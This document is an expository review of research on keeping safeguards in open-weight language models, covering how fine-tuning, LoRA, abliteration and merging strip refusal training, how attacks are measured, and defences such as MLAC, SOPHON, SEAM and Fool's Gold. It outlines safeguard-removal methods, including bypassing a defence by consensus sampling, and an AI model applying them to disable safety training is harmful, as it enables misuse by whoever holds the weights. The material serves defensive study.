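# Coupling safeguards to capabilities in open-weight AI models

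## Open-weight models, their derivatives and how safeguards are lost

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually build in safeguards before release, for example by training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Anyone with the weights can then train the model further, which often removes the safeguards but leaves the model's abilities. Since about 2023, several research groups have tried to tie safeguards to abilities, so that removing the safeguards also damages the model. Whether that can work depends on how training changes the weights and what a safeguard consists of.

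### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure takes in text, passes it through layers that multiply and add, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Much of the research on safeguards uses models with seven or eight billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

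Training is a search for weights that make good outputs probable. Each training example pairs an input x with a wanted output y. The loss is a number that measures how far the model falls short on the examples. For language models it is usually

L(θ) = −average of log p(y | x; θ),

where θ stands for all the weights at once and p is the probability that the model gives to the wanted output. The loss is zero when every wanted output has probability one, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. For each weight one can calculate a slope: how quickly the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. The slopes together make up the gradient, ∇L. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little way against its slope,

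θ(new) = θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the shift, and then does the same again with fresh examples. One such update is a step. Researchers often state the effort behind an attack as a number of steps.

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that already work well and uses a much smaller and more specific set of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, while a fine-tuning run can consist of a hundred examples.

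Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, and gradient descent changes only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the two thin matrices have about 262,000 entries in total, or 1.6% as many. People can store and share these matrices as a separate small file, called an adapter, which makes LoRA suitable for phones and other small devices, according to *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that such methods now let individual developers adapt a general model at relatively low cost.

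### How one model becomes many

A derivative is a model made from one or more existing models, in one of four ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of a released model on new data. Editing alters selected weights directly, usually to change one fact or one behaviour. Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply as a weighted average, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that it sometimes needs no graphics processor. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another.

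*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) draws the boundary differently, counting a model as derived only if its makers took another model's weights and trained, merged or quantized them (quantization stores weights at lower precision). This excludes distilled models, which don't reuse weights. But a distilled model can acquire the original model's abilities, so it should count as a derivative in discussions of safeguards.

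Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing models, held 1.86 million derivatives when researchers mapped the family trees of its models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Some trees ran to many generations. Most of this activity is innocent. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

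### The developer moves once

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it, filter its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the earlier one. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because removing the file from Hugging Face would leave every existing copy working. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. A filter shipped with the weights gives no protection either, since whoever runs the model can switch it off.

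The developer can therefore add safeguards only before release, whereas anyone who holds the weights can modify them as often as they like afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards withstand modification, sorts defences by when they act. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a provider who controls the fine-tuning, such as a company that sells it as an online service. For open-weight models, that leaves only the defences the developer applies before release.

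Anyone who holds the weights also acts after the developer, so they can study the defence, try an attack and change the settings if it fails. Hossain and colleagues imitate this by giving their simulated attacker 40 attempts with each method on each model, and the developer has to have anticipated whichever attempt succeeds. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more expensive. Removal may still be cheap, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though nobody has established whether finding suitable training data adds much to the cost. Tamper resistance (how much tampering a safeguard withstands) is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about it means little without a specified attack and budget.

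### Refusing and not knowing

Some safeguards train a model to refuse harmful requests, while others aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of its weights, or at least out of usable form. Developers train refusal after pretraining, either by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals or by training it on people's preferences between answers, until refusal becomes the likely response. The knowledge needed to comply stays in the weights. To target the knowledge itself, developers can filter it out of the pretraining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology that might help someone make a weapon, or try to suppress it afterwards with methods known as unlearning.

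In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for models that lack dangerous knowledge, because a user who tricks one into answering still gets nothing dangerous. This approach applies to fewer kinds of harm than refusal does, though. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has produced durable safeguards when it removed whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

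Refusal is fragile because safety training changes so little of the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal as routing. Pretraining gives the model internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects them to a refusal at the output. Further training can break that connection while leaving the representations intact.

To test this, they fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ordinary instruction-following examples that contained nothing harmful. They then measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests to which the model gave an answer that a second AI model judged unsafe. For general capability they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. These are the results for the Llama model:

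| Harmless fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Extra safety training beforehand helped little. Guo and colleagues also trained versions of both models on 256 or about 10,000 additional refusal examples. These versions complied with none of the harmful requests at first, but after training on 100 harmless examples they complied with 60% to 86% of them.

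Guo and colleagues call the accompanying loss of capability mild, but this understates the general damage to Llama in the runs that changed all the weights. A fall of almost 14 points on MMLU is large, and a score of 28% is barely better than guessing. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is clearer evidence that safeguards can be separated from capabilities with little effort, because harmful compliance rose from 6% to 45% while MMLU fell by about three points. The Qwen results are also clear evidence of this. With 100 examples and all weights free to change, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 64% while the MMLU score fell from 74% to 70%.

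Several further experiments support the routing account. When Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's final-layer activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) into the fine-tuned model, they recovered 97% of the original preference for refusing words over complying words. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology cut compliance from 86% to 35% in one version of the Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another. The apology result is weaker evidence, since an apology makes a refusal the natural continuation for almost any model. The ten-example repair is harder to explain if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

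They also measured how sensitive the model's outputs are to small weight changes in different directions. One direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. A behaviour that depends on so few directions is easy to disrupt by accident.

Training examples whose gradients push against refusal, which others had blamed for the damage, affect how bad it is but are not necessary for it. Guo and colleagues picked out the 100 examples that conflicted least, and harmful compliance still passed 52% in every case. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more possible causes: safety training may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, or only a sparse set of weights, and the much larger amount of pretraining data may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations can all be true together. The routing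 evidence comes from two models of seven and eight billion weights, tested in English, and may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Losing a safeguard by accident

People can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to when they fine-tune it on harmless data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that common, harmless datasets degraded a model's safety, though less than harmful data did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported that even LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusal in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary adaptation thus produces derivatives that have lost the original's safeguards, alongside the ones that people make on purpose.

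A model whose hazardous knowledge has been suppressed can recover it without being taught it again, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must get it from somewhere. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no special connection to biology. Some of the models had learned hazardous biology in pretraining, and the researchers had then suppressed it with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The suppression quickly stopped working in those models. Other models had never seen the hazardous text because it was filtered out of their pretraining data, and they scored no higher on hazardous biology after the fine-tuning than before.

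### The measures

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues built at a cost of more than $200,000. Random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. The original paper reports 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 in the subsets now in use: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

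A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for serious misuse, but a high score is less informative because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Scores in between can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on the biology questions, so a model can score well above 25% with no relevant knowledge. They therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown just the answer options. The other has 1,076 questions and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

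Harmfulness tests measure how readily a model produces harmful text. BeaverTails is a public collection of questions and answers that human annotators labelled by type of harm. Researchers use it both to train models in simulated attacks and as a source of test questions. When it is used for testing, the score is usually the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier flags as harmful. StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so vague or garbled compliance scores low. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings of each fine-tuning or attack method that most weakened the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

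MMLU, the usual measure of general capability, has roughly 14,000 four-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Studies of hazardous biology often split the test by subject. O'Brien and colleagues report scores on the 53 subjects furthest from biology separately from scores on school and college biology, which shows whether a defence has also removed related but harmless knowledge. MMLU has only exam-style questions, but its scores track other abilities fairly well. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, by a tenth or more, scores for conversation, coding, mathematics and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

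Harmfulness and capability scores should be read together, because an attacker who tries only to raise a model's StrongREJECT harmfulness score can badly damage its capabilities. In one run with no limit on damage, the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score. Results from most defence papers are harder to compare. The same researchers checked whether the papers behind four well-known defences used any of three common safety tests and three common capability tests. No two papers shared a safety test, and only two shared a capability test, MMLU.

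## What it means to couple a safeguard to a capability

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to misuse it needs the result to answer harmful requests and to stay capable enough for the answers to be useful. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) start their survey of defences in *A Few Steps Further* from this point, and count a defence as working if it denies the attacker either condition.

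### Definitions

Let θ₀ be the released weights, H(θ) a harmfulness score such as StrongREJECT, and C(θ) a general capability score such as MMLU. The attacker's budget B fixes which methods, how much data and how many steps they can use. A safeguard is separable at budget B if the attacker can reach some weights θ for which

H(θ) ≥ h and C(θ) ≥ (1 − τ) · C(θ₀),

where h is the harmfulness the attacker needs and τ is the share of capability they would give up. Hossain and colleagues' 90% threshold for a successful attack corresponds to τ = 0.1.

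A safeguard is coupled at budget B if an attacker with that budget can reach harmful models, but all of them fall below the capability line. If the attacker can't reach any harmful model, the safeguard has held by blocking the attack rather than by coupling.

Failed attacks cannot prove that a safeguard is coupled to a capability, because the next attack might succeed, and one success is enough to prove the safeguard separable. A published claim of coupling therefore applies only to the attacks tried so far.

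### Four effects that look alike

Defences can produce low scores for harmful usefulness in several ways, which are hard to tell apart when tested at a single small attack budget. An evaluator can distinguish them by tracking both harmfulness and capability as the attack continues, and by running the same attack on an undefended copy of the model for comparison.

| Effect of the defence | Harmfulness during the attack | General capability during the attack | What the attacker lacks |
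|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks relearning | Stays low | Stays high | A useful training signal |
| Degrades capability | Rises | Falls | A model worth using |
| Slows training | Rises, but later than in the undefended model | Stays high | Time or computing power |
| Keeps the knowledge out from the start | Refusals vanish, but answers lack substance | Stays high outside the missing field | Training data |

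Blocking and slowing differ only in how many steps the attack runs, because a defence that blocks an attack for 100 steps may just slow one that runs for 10,000. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other systems. They double the number of steps and see whether the attack does better. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

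In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) criticise earlier defences because they make harmful fine-tuning harder, but the gradient on harmful data still leads towards a harmful model. A higher learning rate or more data therefore overcomes them.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data can produce a very durable safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology data, but that safeguard isn't coupled to the model's other abilities. If someone obtains the missing material and teaches it to the model, there is no reason to expect those abilities to suffer.

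### Fifteen defences, two strategies, four templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by their intended effect on an attacker. Twelve are blocking defences ("anchoring" in the paper), which are meant to keep the loss on harmful answers high while the attacker tries to lower it. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, produce self-degrading models ("self-destruction" in the paper), in which this loss may fall but general capability should fall with it.

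The survey also sorts the defences into templates by the loss that the developer minimises before release. All fifteen defences start with the same alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c. The safety term L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability term L_c is low when it handles ordinary ones well. Each template then adds to this loss. In these additions, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, D_h is a set of harmful examples, D_c is a set of ordinary examples, and α, β and λ are weights that the developer chooses.

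| Template | Loss to minimise | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | L_align − βL_h + αR_purge | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | L_align + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack with D_h | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
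| Coupling trap | L_align + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | SEAM, SDD |

In the robust-basin template, the developer looks for the disturbance δ, within an allowed set Δ, that most damages the model's alignment, and trains the model to behave well despite it. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations, and VAA disturbs its weights. LoX gets a similar effect without further training by strengthening the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced.

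Information removal targets what the model has stored. Subtracting L_h raises the loss on harmful answers, and the term R_purge destroys useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces. RepNoise destroys this structure by pushing those activations towards random noise.

In a look-ahead defence, the developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning attack, obtains the resulting weights θ′, and uses a penalty R to shape how the model behaves at those weights. The choice of R determines whether the defence is blocking or self-degrading. Booster is blocking because it penalises the progress that a simulated harmful step makes. CTRAP is self-degrading because it trains the attacked model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token.

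A coupling trap is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's ordinary abilities, and it is built without simulating an attack. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions, which means a training step that improves harmful answers worsens ordinary ones. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, and undoing that behavior is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

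The boundaries are loose. The paper's table lists AntiDote under the robust basin, but the text describes it as a look-ahead defence. The two strategies also describe what each method's designers intended, which may not be what happens under attack. The sorting is most useful for showing a weakness that all four templates share. Each assumes a limited kind of attack, such as a bounded disturbance or a short simulated run, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences by simply training for longer, and harmfulness rose in all 72 runs.

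### Making the answers unreliable

Another kind of defence lets the attacker remove refusal and keep the model's general capability. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will remove refusal by abliteration, which finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and deletes it from the weight matrices. This takes minutes and needs no training. Russinovich simulates the edit during training and teaches the edited model to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical element wrong. Separate loss terms preserve the unedited model's original behaviour.

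A harmless version of the experiment shows that training can give a model a behaviour that appears almost only after the edit. Russinovich trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to produce a marker phrase on certain prompts while simulating the edit. The released model then produced the phrase in 0.55% of responses, and the edited model in 99.98%. In the full defence, seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. After the attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to unseen hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw. That was at least 27 percentage points more than in undefended models under the same attack.

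These models are a problem for the definition of separability, because after an attack they comply with harmful requests and keep their general capability. H(θ) therefore has to measure whether harmful answers are correct. StrongREJECT doesn't do this reliably, since it rewards specific and convincing answers. The defence is a narrower coupling, between refusal and accuracy on hazardous subjects.

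Russinovich also bypassed the defence for 8.3% of the test prompts, recovering a fully usable procedure by sampling 64 answers from Qwen3-14B and taking the consensus. An attacker who could check every element for correctness would have recovered one for 41.7%. The defence fails completely if the developer has already published an undefended version of the model.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer adds noise to a model until it produces gibberish. Nobody could easily make a harmful and capable model from it, but the safeguard is worthless. The formula above doesn't rule this out because it compares derivatives only with the released weights, so a useless release sets a capability threshold that almost any model meets. C(θ₀) must therefore also be close to the score of the same model without the defence. Every defence in the survey includes L_c for this reason, but including it doesn't guarantee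 that the model stays capable. The VAA version of the Zephyr-7B model scored 42.5% on capability tests before any attack, against 66.4% for the undefended model.

If removing a safeguard reduces a model's capability by 2%, the safeguard is separable under the 10% rule. A loss that small is also hard to detect. On the survey's 600-question capability test, a model with 50% accuracy would lose one percentage point, while the standard error is about two. The 10% rule is only a convention, because the loss needed to deter an attacker depends on what other models they can get. If an attack lowers a coupled model's score from 80% to 65%, and the best unguarded model available elsewhere scores 60%, the attacked model is still the attacker's best choice.

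An attacker might also restore a collapsed capability by training on ordinary text, so the budget B has to include repair. Work on refusal gives some reason to expect that repair could take little data. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusal after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones, and in one Llama model the repair raised the MMLU score by two points. If harmful fine-tuning of a self-degrading model likewise disconnects general abilities without erasing them, a little ordinary data may restore them, and a capability score taken right after the attack would overstate the damage.

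Finally, a model might resist all fine-tuning. This would stop attackers who rely on fine-tuning, but also people who adapt open-weight models for ordinary work, so a useful defence has to block only harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues test for this by fine-tuning their defended models on harmless tasks, including sentiment classification and school mathematics, and report those scores separately from the scores before fine-tuning. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop harmful examples from contributing gradients. After continued harmless training, the defended model still separated safe examples from harmful ones, although the boundary between them had moved. The defence can fail if some harmful examples get past it.

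### Safety training that avoids capability

Much current work on safety training tries to separate safeguards from capability rather than couple them. Safety training often lowers general capability, an effect known as the alignment tax, and several groups have tried to reduce it by limiting safety training to changes that do not affect capability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, first compute gradients on small sets of general data, with 100 to 200 examples being enough for each. These gradients mark the directions in which a weight change would affect capability. The method then removes from every safety gradient g the part that lies along them,

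g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary two-stage safety training cut the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67% to 43%. With the projection it fell only to 58%. The price was a slightly lower safety score on StrongREJECT's questions, 94% against almost 100%.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, work with activations. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and K its inputs when the model does general tasks, so that its outputs are V = WK. If the change Δ made by safety training satisfies ΔK = 0, then

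(W + Δ)K = WK = V,

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. In practice the condition holds approximately. Safety training of this kind reduced the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one test from 7.5% to 0.2%. Most of its general scores moved by less than a point, and the largest fall was from 96% to 93%.

The same equation implies that subtracting Δ leaves the layer's outputs on general tasks unchanged, so the safeguard can be removed with almost no loss of capability. Attackers won't know Δ unless the developer has published the model from before safety training. But they can collect general data, estimate K themselves, and restrict their fine-tuning to changes that satisfy the equation.

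It is still unclear whether orthogonal safety training makes safeguards easier to remove in practice. Neither group tried to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning in its main experiments. Sun and colleagues did test an automated jailbreak, which searches for wording that gets a model to comply. It succeeded on 26% of requests with the projection and 32% without, but resistance to prompts is little evidence of resistance to changes in the weights.

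Ordinary safety training does not couple a safeguard to a capability, even when it greatly reduces capability. If an attacker can recover some of the lost capability by undoing the training, that loss, known as the alignment tax, is a reason to remove the safeguard. In a coupled model, the capability would have to stay when the developer adds the safeguard and fall when someone removes it.

Projection can also help preserve safeguards during later fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses it to keep a model's responses to harmful inputs fixed while a user fine-tunes the model, and reports low harmfulness even when 20% of the user's data is unsafe. This helps careful users avoid weakening the safeguards by accident, but an attacker would leave the projection out.

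### The geometry of losing alignment

If safety depends on a few directions among billions, fine-tuning for an unrelated task ought to miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain mathematically why it may not. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of a safety behaviour is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. A few directions dominate F. If there are d of them among n weights, a random change puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, which is almost nothing.

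But fine-tuning follows a curved path. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g,

where g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and ∇g describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The first term may avoid the sensitive directions while the second bends into them. The drift into those directions then grows as t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of the drift, grows at least as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

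The proof applies only early in training, and it assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not check this assumption directly, because computing the curvature took too much computation. They confirmed that a few directions dominate F, and found that the overlap between a fine-tuning update and those directions mostly distinguished harmful datasets from harmless ones when all the weights could change, but not with LoRA. Their claim that collapse is inevitable goes further than their results. LoRA training on school mathematics raised the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, but Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about 1.1.

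Other studies also find safety concentrated in a small part of the model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when weights were moved from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training, refusal transferred mainly with the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and much less with the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. In *LoX* (2025), models kept more of their safety through fine-tuning when more of the original safety update survived in its strongest directions. However, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions with the most influence on safety amplify useful and harmful behaviour alike. These findings are compatible because a behaviour can depend on a few directions that other behaviours also use.

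If a safeguard and a model's capabilities share directions, removing the safeguard carelessly would damage the capabilities too, which may be why Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning damaged Llama so badly. But an attacker needs only one method that avoids this damage, and LoRA weakened the same model's refusal with little damage. The overlap from ordinary training is therefore too weak to count as coupling, and a developer would have to deliberately train a stronger link.

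### The argument in five premises

Coupled safeguards would limit the spread of harmful derivatives only if all of the following hold.

1. A coupling can be built. Developers can train a model that performs normally at release, accepts ordinary fine-tuning and loses general capability when someone removes its safeguards.
2. The coupling survives adaptive attack, meaning an attack that someone chooses with knowledge of the defence. Longer training and later repair both count. The coupling has to withstand the most skilled attacker, because one person can remove a safeguard and upload the result for everybody else.
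3. The coupling covers every way of making a derivative. A trap that works through gradients may do nothing against merging or distillation, since neither requires anyone to fine-tune the protected model.
4. Users and developers accept the cost, which may include lower scores at release, extra training and more trouble with legitimate fine-tuning.
5. Selection then favours guarded derivatives, those that have kept the original model's safeguards, over unguarded ones that have lost them. This depends on fitness, the rate at which people copy, use and build upon each type. Damage from removal lowers the fitness of unguarded derivatives only if users care about the lost capability and cannot get an equally good unguarded model elsewhere.

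## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Before releasing a model, a developer using a look-ahead defence simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy, then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the weights should be a poor starting point for such attacks.

The technique comes from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. Here the developer instead looks for starting weights that make a fine-tuning attack less likely to succeed. The inner training loop simulates the attack, and the outer loop changes the starting weights in response. If a(θ) is the total change the attack makes to the starting weights θ, the attacked weights are θ′ = θ + a(θ). The outer loop lowers both the loss on ordinary tasks and a penalty R(θ′), which is high when the attack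 has succeeded.

To adjust the starting weights, the outer loop needs the gradient of R(θ′) with respect to θ. By the chain rule this is

(I + ∂a/∂θ)ᵀ ∇R(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket describes how the attacked weights would shift if the starting weights shifted. For an attack of one step with learning rate η, it equals I − ηH, where H holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss for every pair of weights. An attack of 64 steps multiplies 64 such brackets together, which takes too much computation for a large model. Developers can avoid this with a first-order approximation, which treats a(θ) as a constant and leaves only ∇R(θ′). They calculate the slope at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. The approximation ignores how a new starting point would alter the attacker's path.

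In the next three methods, R measures only the attacked model's performance on the harmful task. None of them trains the attacked model to lose its general capability, so they mostly block harmful fine-tuning and do not couple the safeguard to that capability. This is true even of the earliest method, whose inventors called the results "self-destructing models".

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, began from the choice an attacker faces. Someone with a harmful task in mind can fine-tune a pretrained model or train one from random weights. If the pretrained model offers no advantage, the attacker gains nothing by downloading it. Henderson and colleagues call the search for such models task blocking, and for an attacker with n training examples, D_n, they define the advantage as

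E(θ) = max M(f(θ, D_n)) − max M(f(θʳ, D_n)).

Here f is a fine-tuning procedure, M is the score on the harmful task, θʳ is a set of random weights, and each maximum covers all the procedures that the attacker has the resources to try. Blocking has fully succeeded when E is zero or less. Because even a random model may eventually learn the task when data are plentiful, they also define an advantage in computing power, which is how much less of it the attacker needs to reach a given score than with random weights. Their experiments measure only the advantage in data. Neither definition includes the attacked model's other abilities.

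Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), works on a classifier made up of a language model and a small output layer that turns the model's activations into a label. Each round goes as follows.

1. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, using an output layer and a learning rate that belong to the simulated attacker.
2. The outer loop measures the harmful loss after each of the K steps. It changes the attacker's starting output layer and learning rate to lower that loss, so the opponent improves as training goes on.
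3. The outer loop also changes the language model's weights to raise the same loss, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. Without the desired task, nothing would stop the training from wrecking the whole model.

When a harmful task has only two possible answers, a model that always answers wrongly has a very high loss, but an attacker can reverse its answers. MLAC therefore rescales the attacker's predictions as favourably as possible before measuring the loss, so that training doesn't reward a model for being reliably wrong.

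Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender, which stood in for the automated detection of minorities by a hostile government. On the original text, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

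The experiment used 50,000 rounds of training on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and gave the attacker 50 attempts with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and frozen layers. The attacker could choose between these attempts using the same data that produced the final score, an advantage that real attackers would not have. At every dataset size, the protected model learned to identify gender about as well as a model with random weights. Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information about the harmful task from the model's activations without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect, so the protection seems to come from the simulation. Simulating 16 steps was enough to give nearly random performance, even though the attacks in the test ran for up to 1,000.

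In this small test, MLAC had to block one yes-or-no task, and the developer had data for exactly that task. The protected model learned to identify professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether people could still adapt it to other harmless tasks. They also expected attackers to find ways around the protection, for example by resetting part of the network to random values, which would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

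### Non-fine-tunable image models

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image models and called it non-fine-tunable learning. The method is meant to preserve performance on the original domain, the kind of data the developer trained the model for. Fine-tuning on the restricted domain, the kind of data on which the developer wants every fine-tuned version to fail, should take at least as many resources as training a new model from scratch.

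SOPHON alternates between two kinds of training step. A fine-tuning suppression step simulates a 50-step attack on restricted data, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size, and adds up the attacked model's errors after each simulated step. It then uses the first-order approximation to adjust the starting weights to increase this total. Next, a normal training reinforcement step trains the model on the original domain. Deng and colleagues repeated this pair of steps 800 times.

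The simplest version, which raises the attacker's usual training loss, proved unstable. Let ŷᵢ be the probability that a classifier gives to class i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's raw score for class i is

ŷᵢ − yᵢ.

The gradient of the loss gets larger as the model gets worse. This suits ordinary training, where the updates shrink as the errors do. A defender tries to increase the error, so the updates grow, and in some runs the loss jumped abruptly or became NaN (not a number).

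Deng and colleagues replaced this loss with two others whose gradients fade as suppression succeeds. The first, inverse cross-entropy, is −log(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the probability the model gives the correct class. Its gradient approaches zero as the model stops choosing that class. The second pushes the model towards giving each of the C classes the same probability, with gradient ŷᵢ − 1/C. The second loss needs no labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the restricted images, whereas inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the task that the labels describe. A developer could use inverse cross-entropy to stop a model from classifying faces by race while still letting it classify them by other features.

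In their main test, Deng and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on ten classes of photographs, with CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, as the restricted domain. They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 steps. The unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy, and a new model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON model reached 15.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its accuracy on the original photographs was 96.2%, down from 99.6%. With four other image collections as restricted domains, accuracy after fine-tuning also stayed below 20%.

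SOPHON also protected an image generator against learning to produce faces. Such models predict the noise in an image and remove it, and SOPHON trained this one to predict no noise in restricted images. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch, but it had fallen from 0.990 and was still falling.

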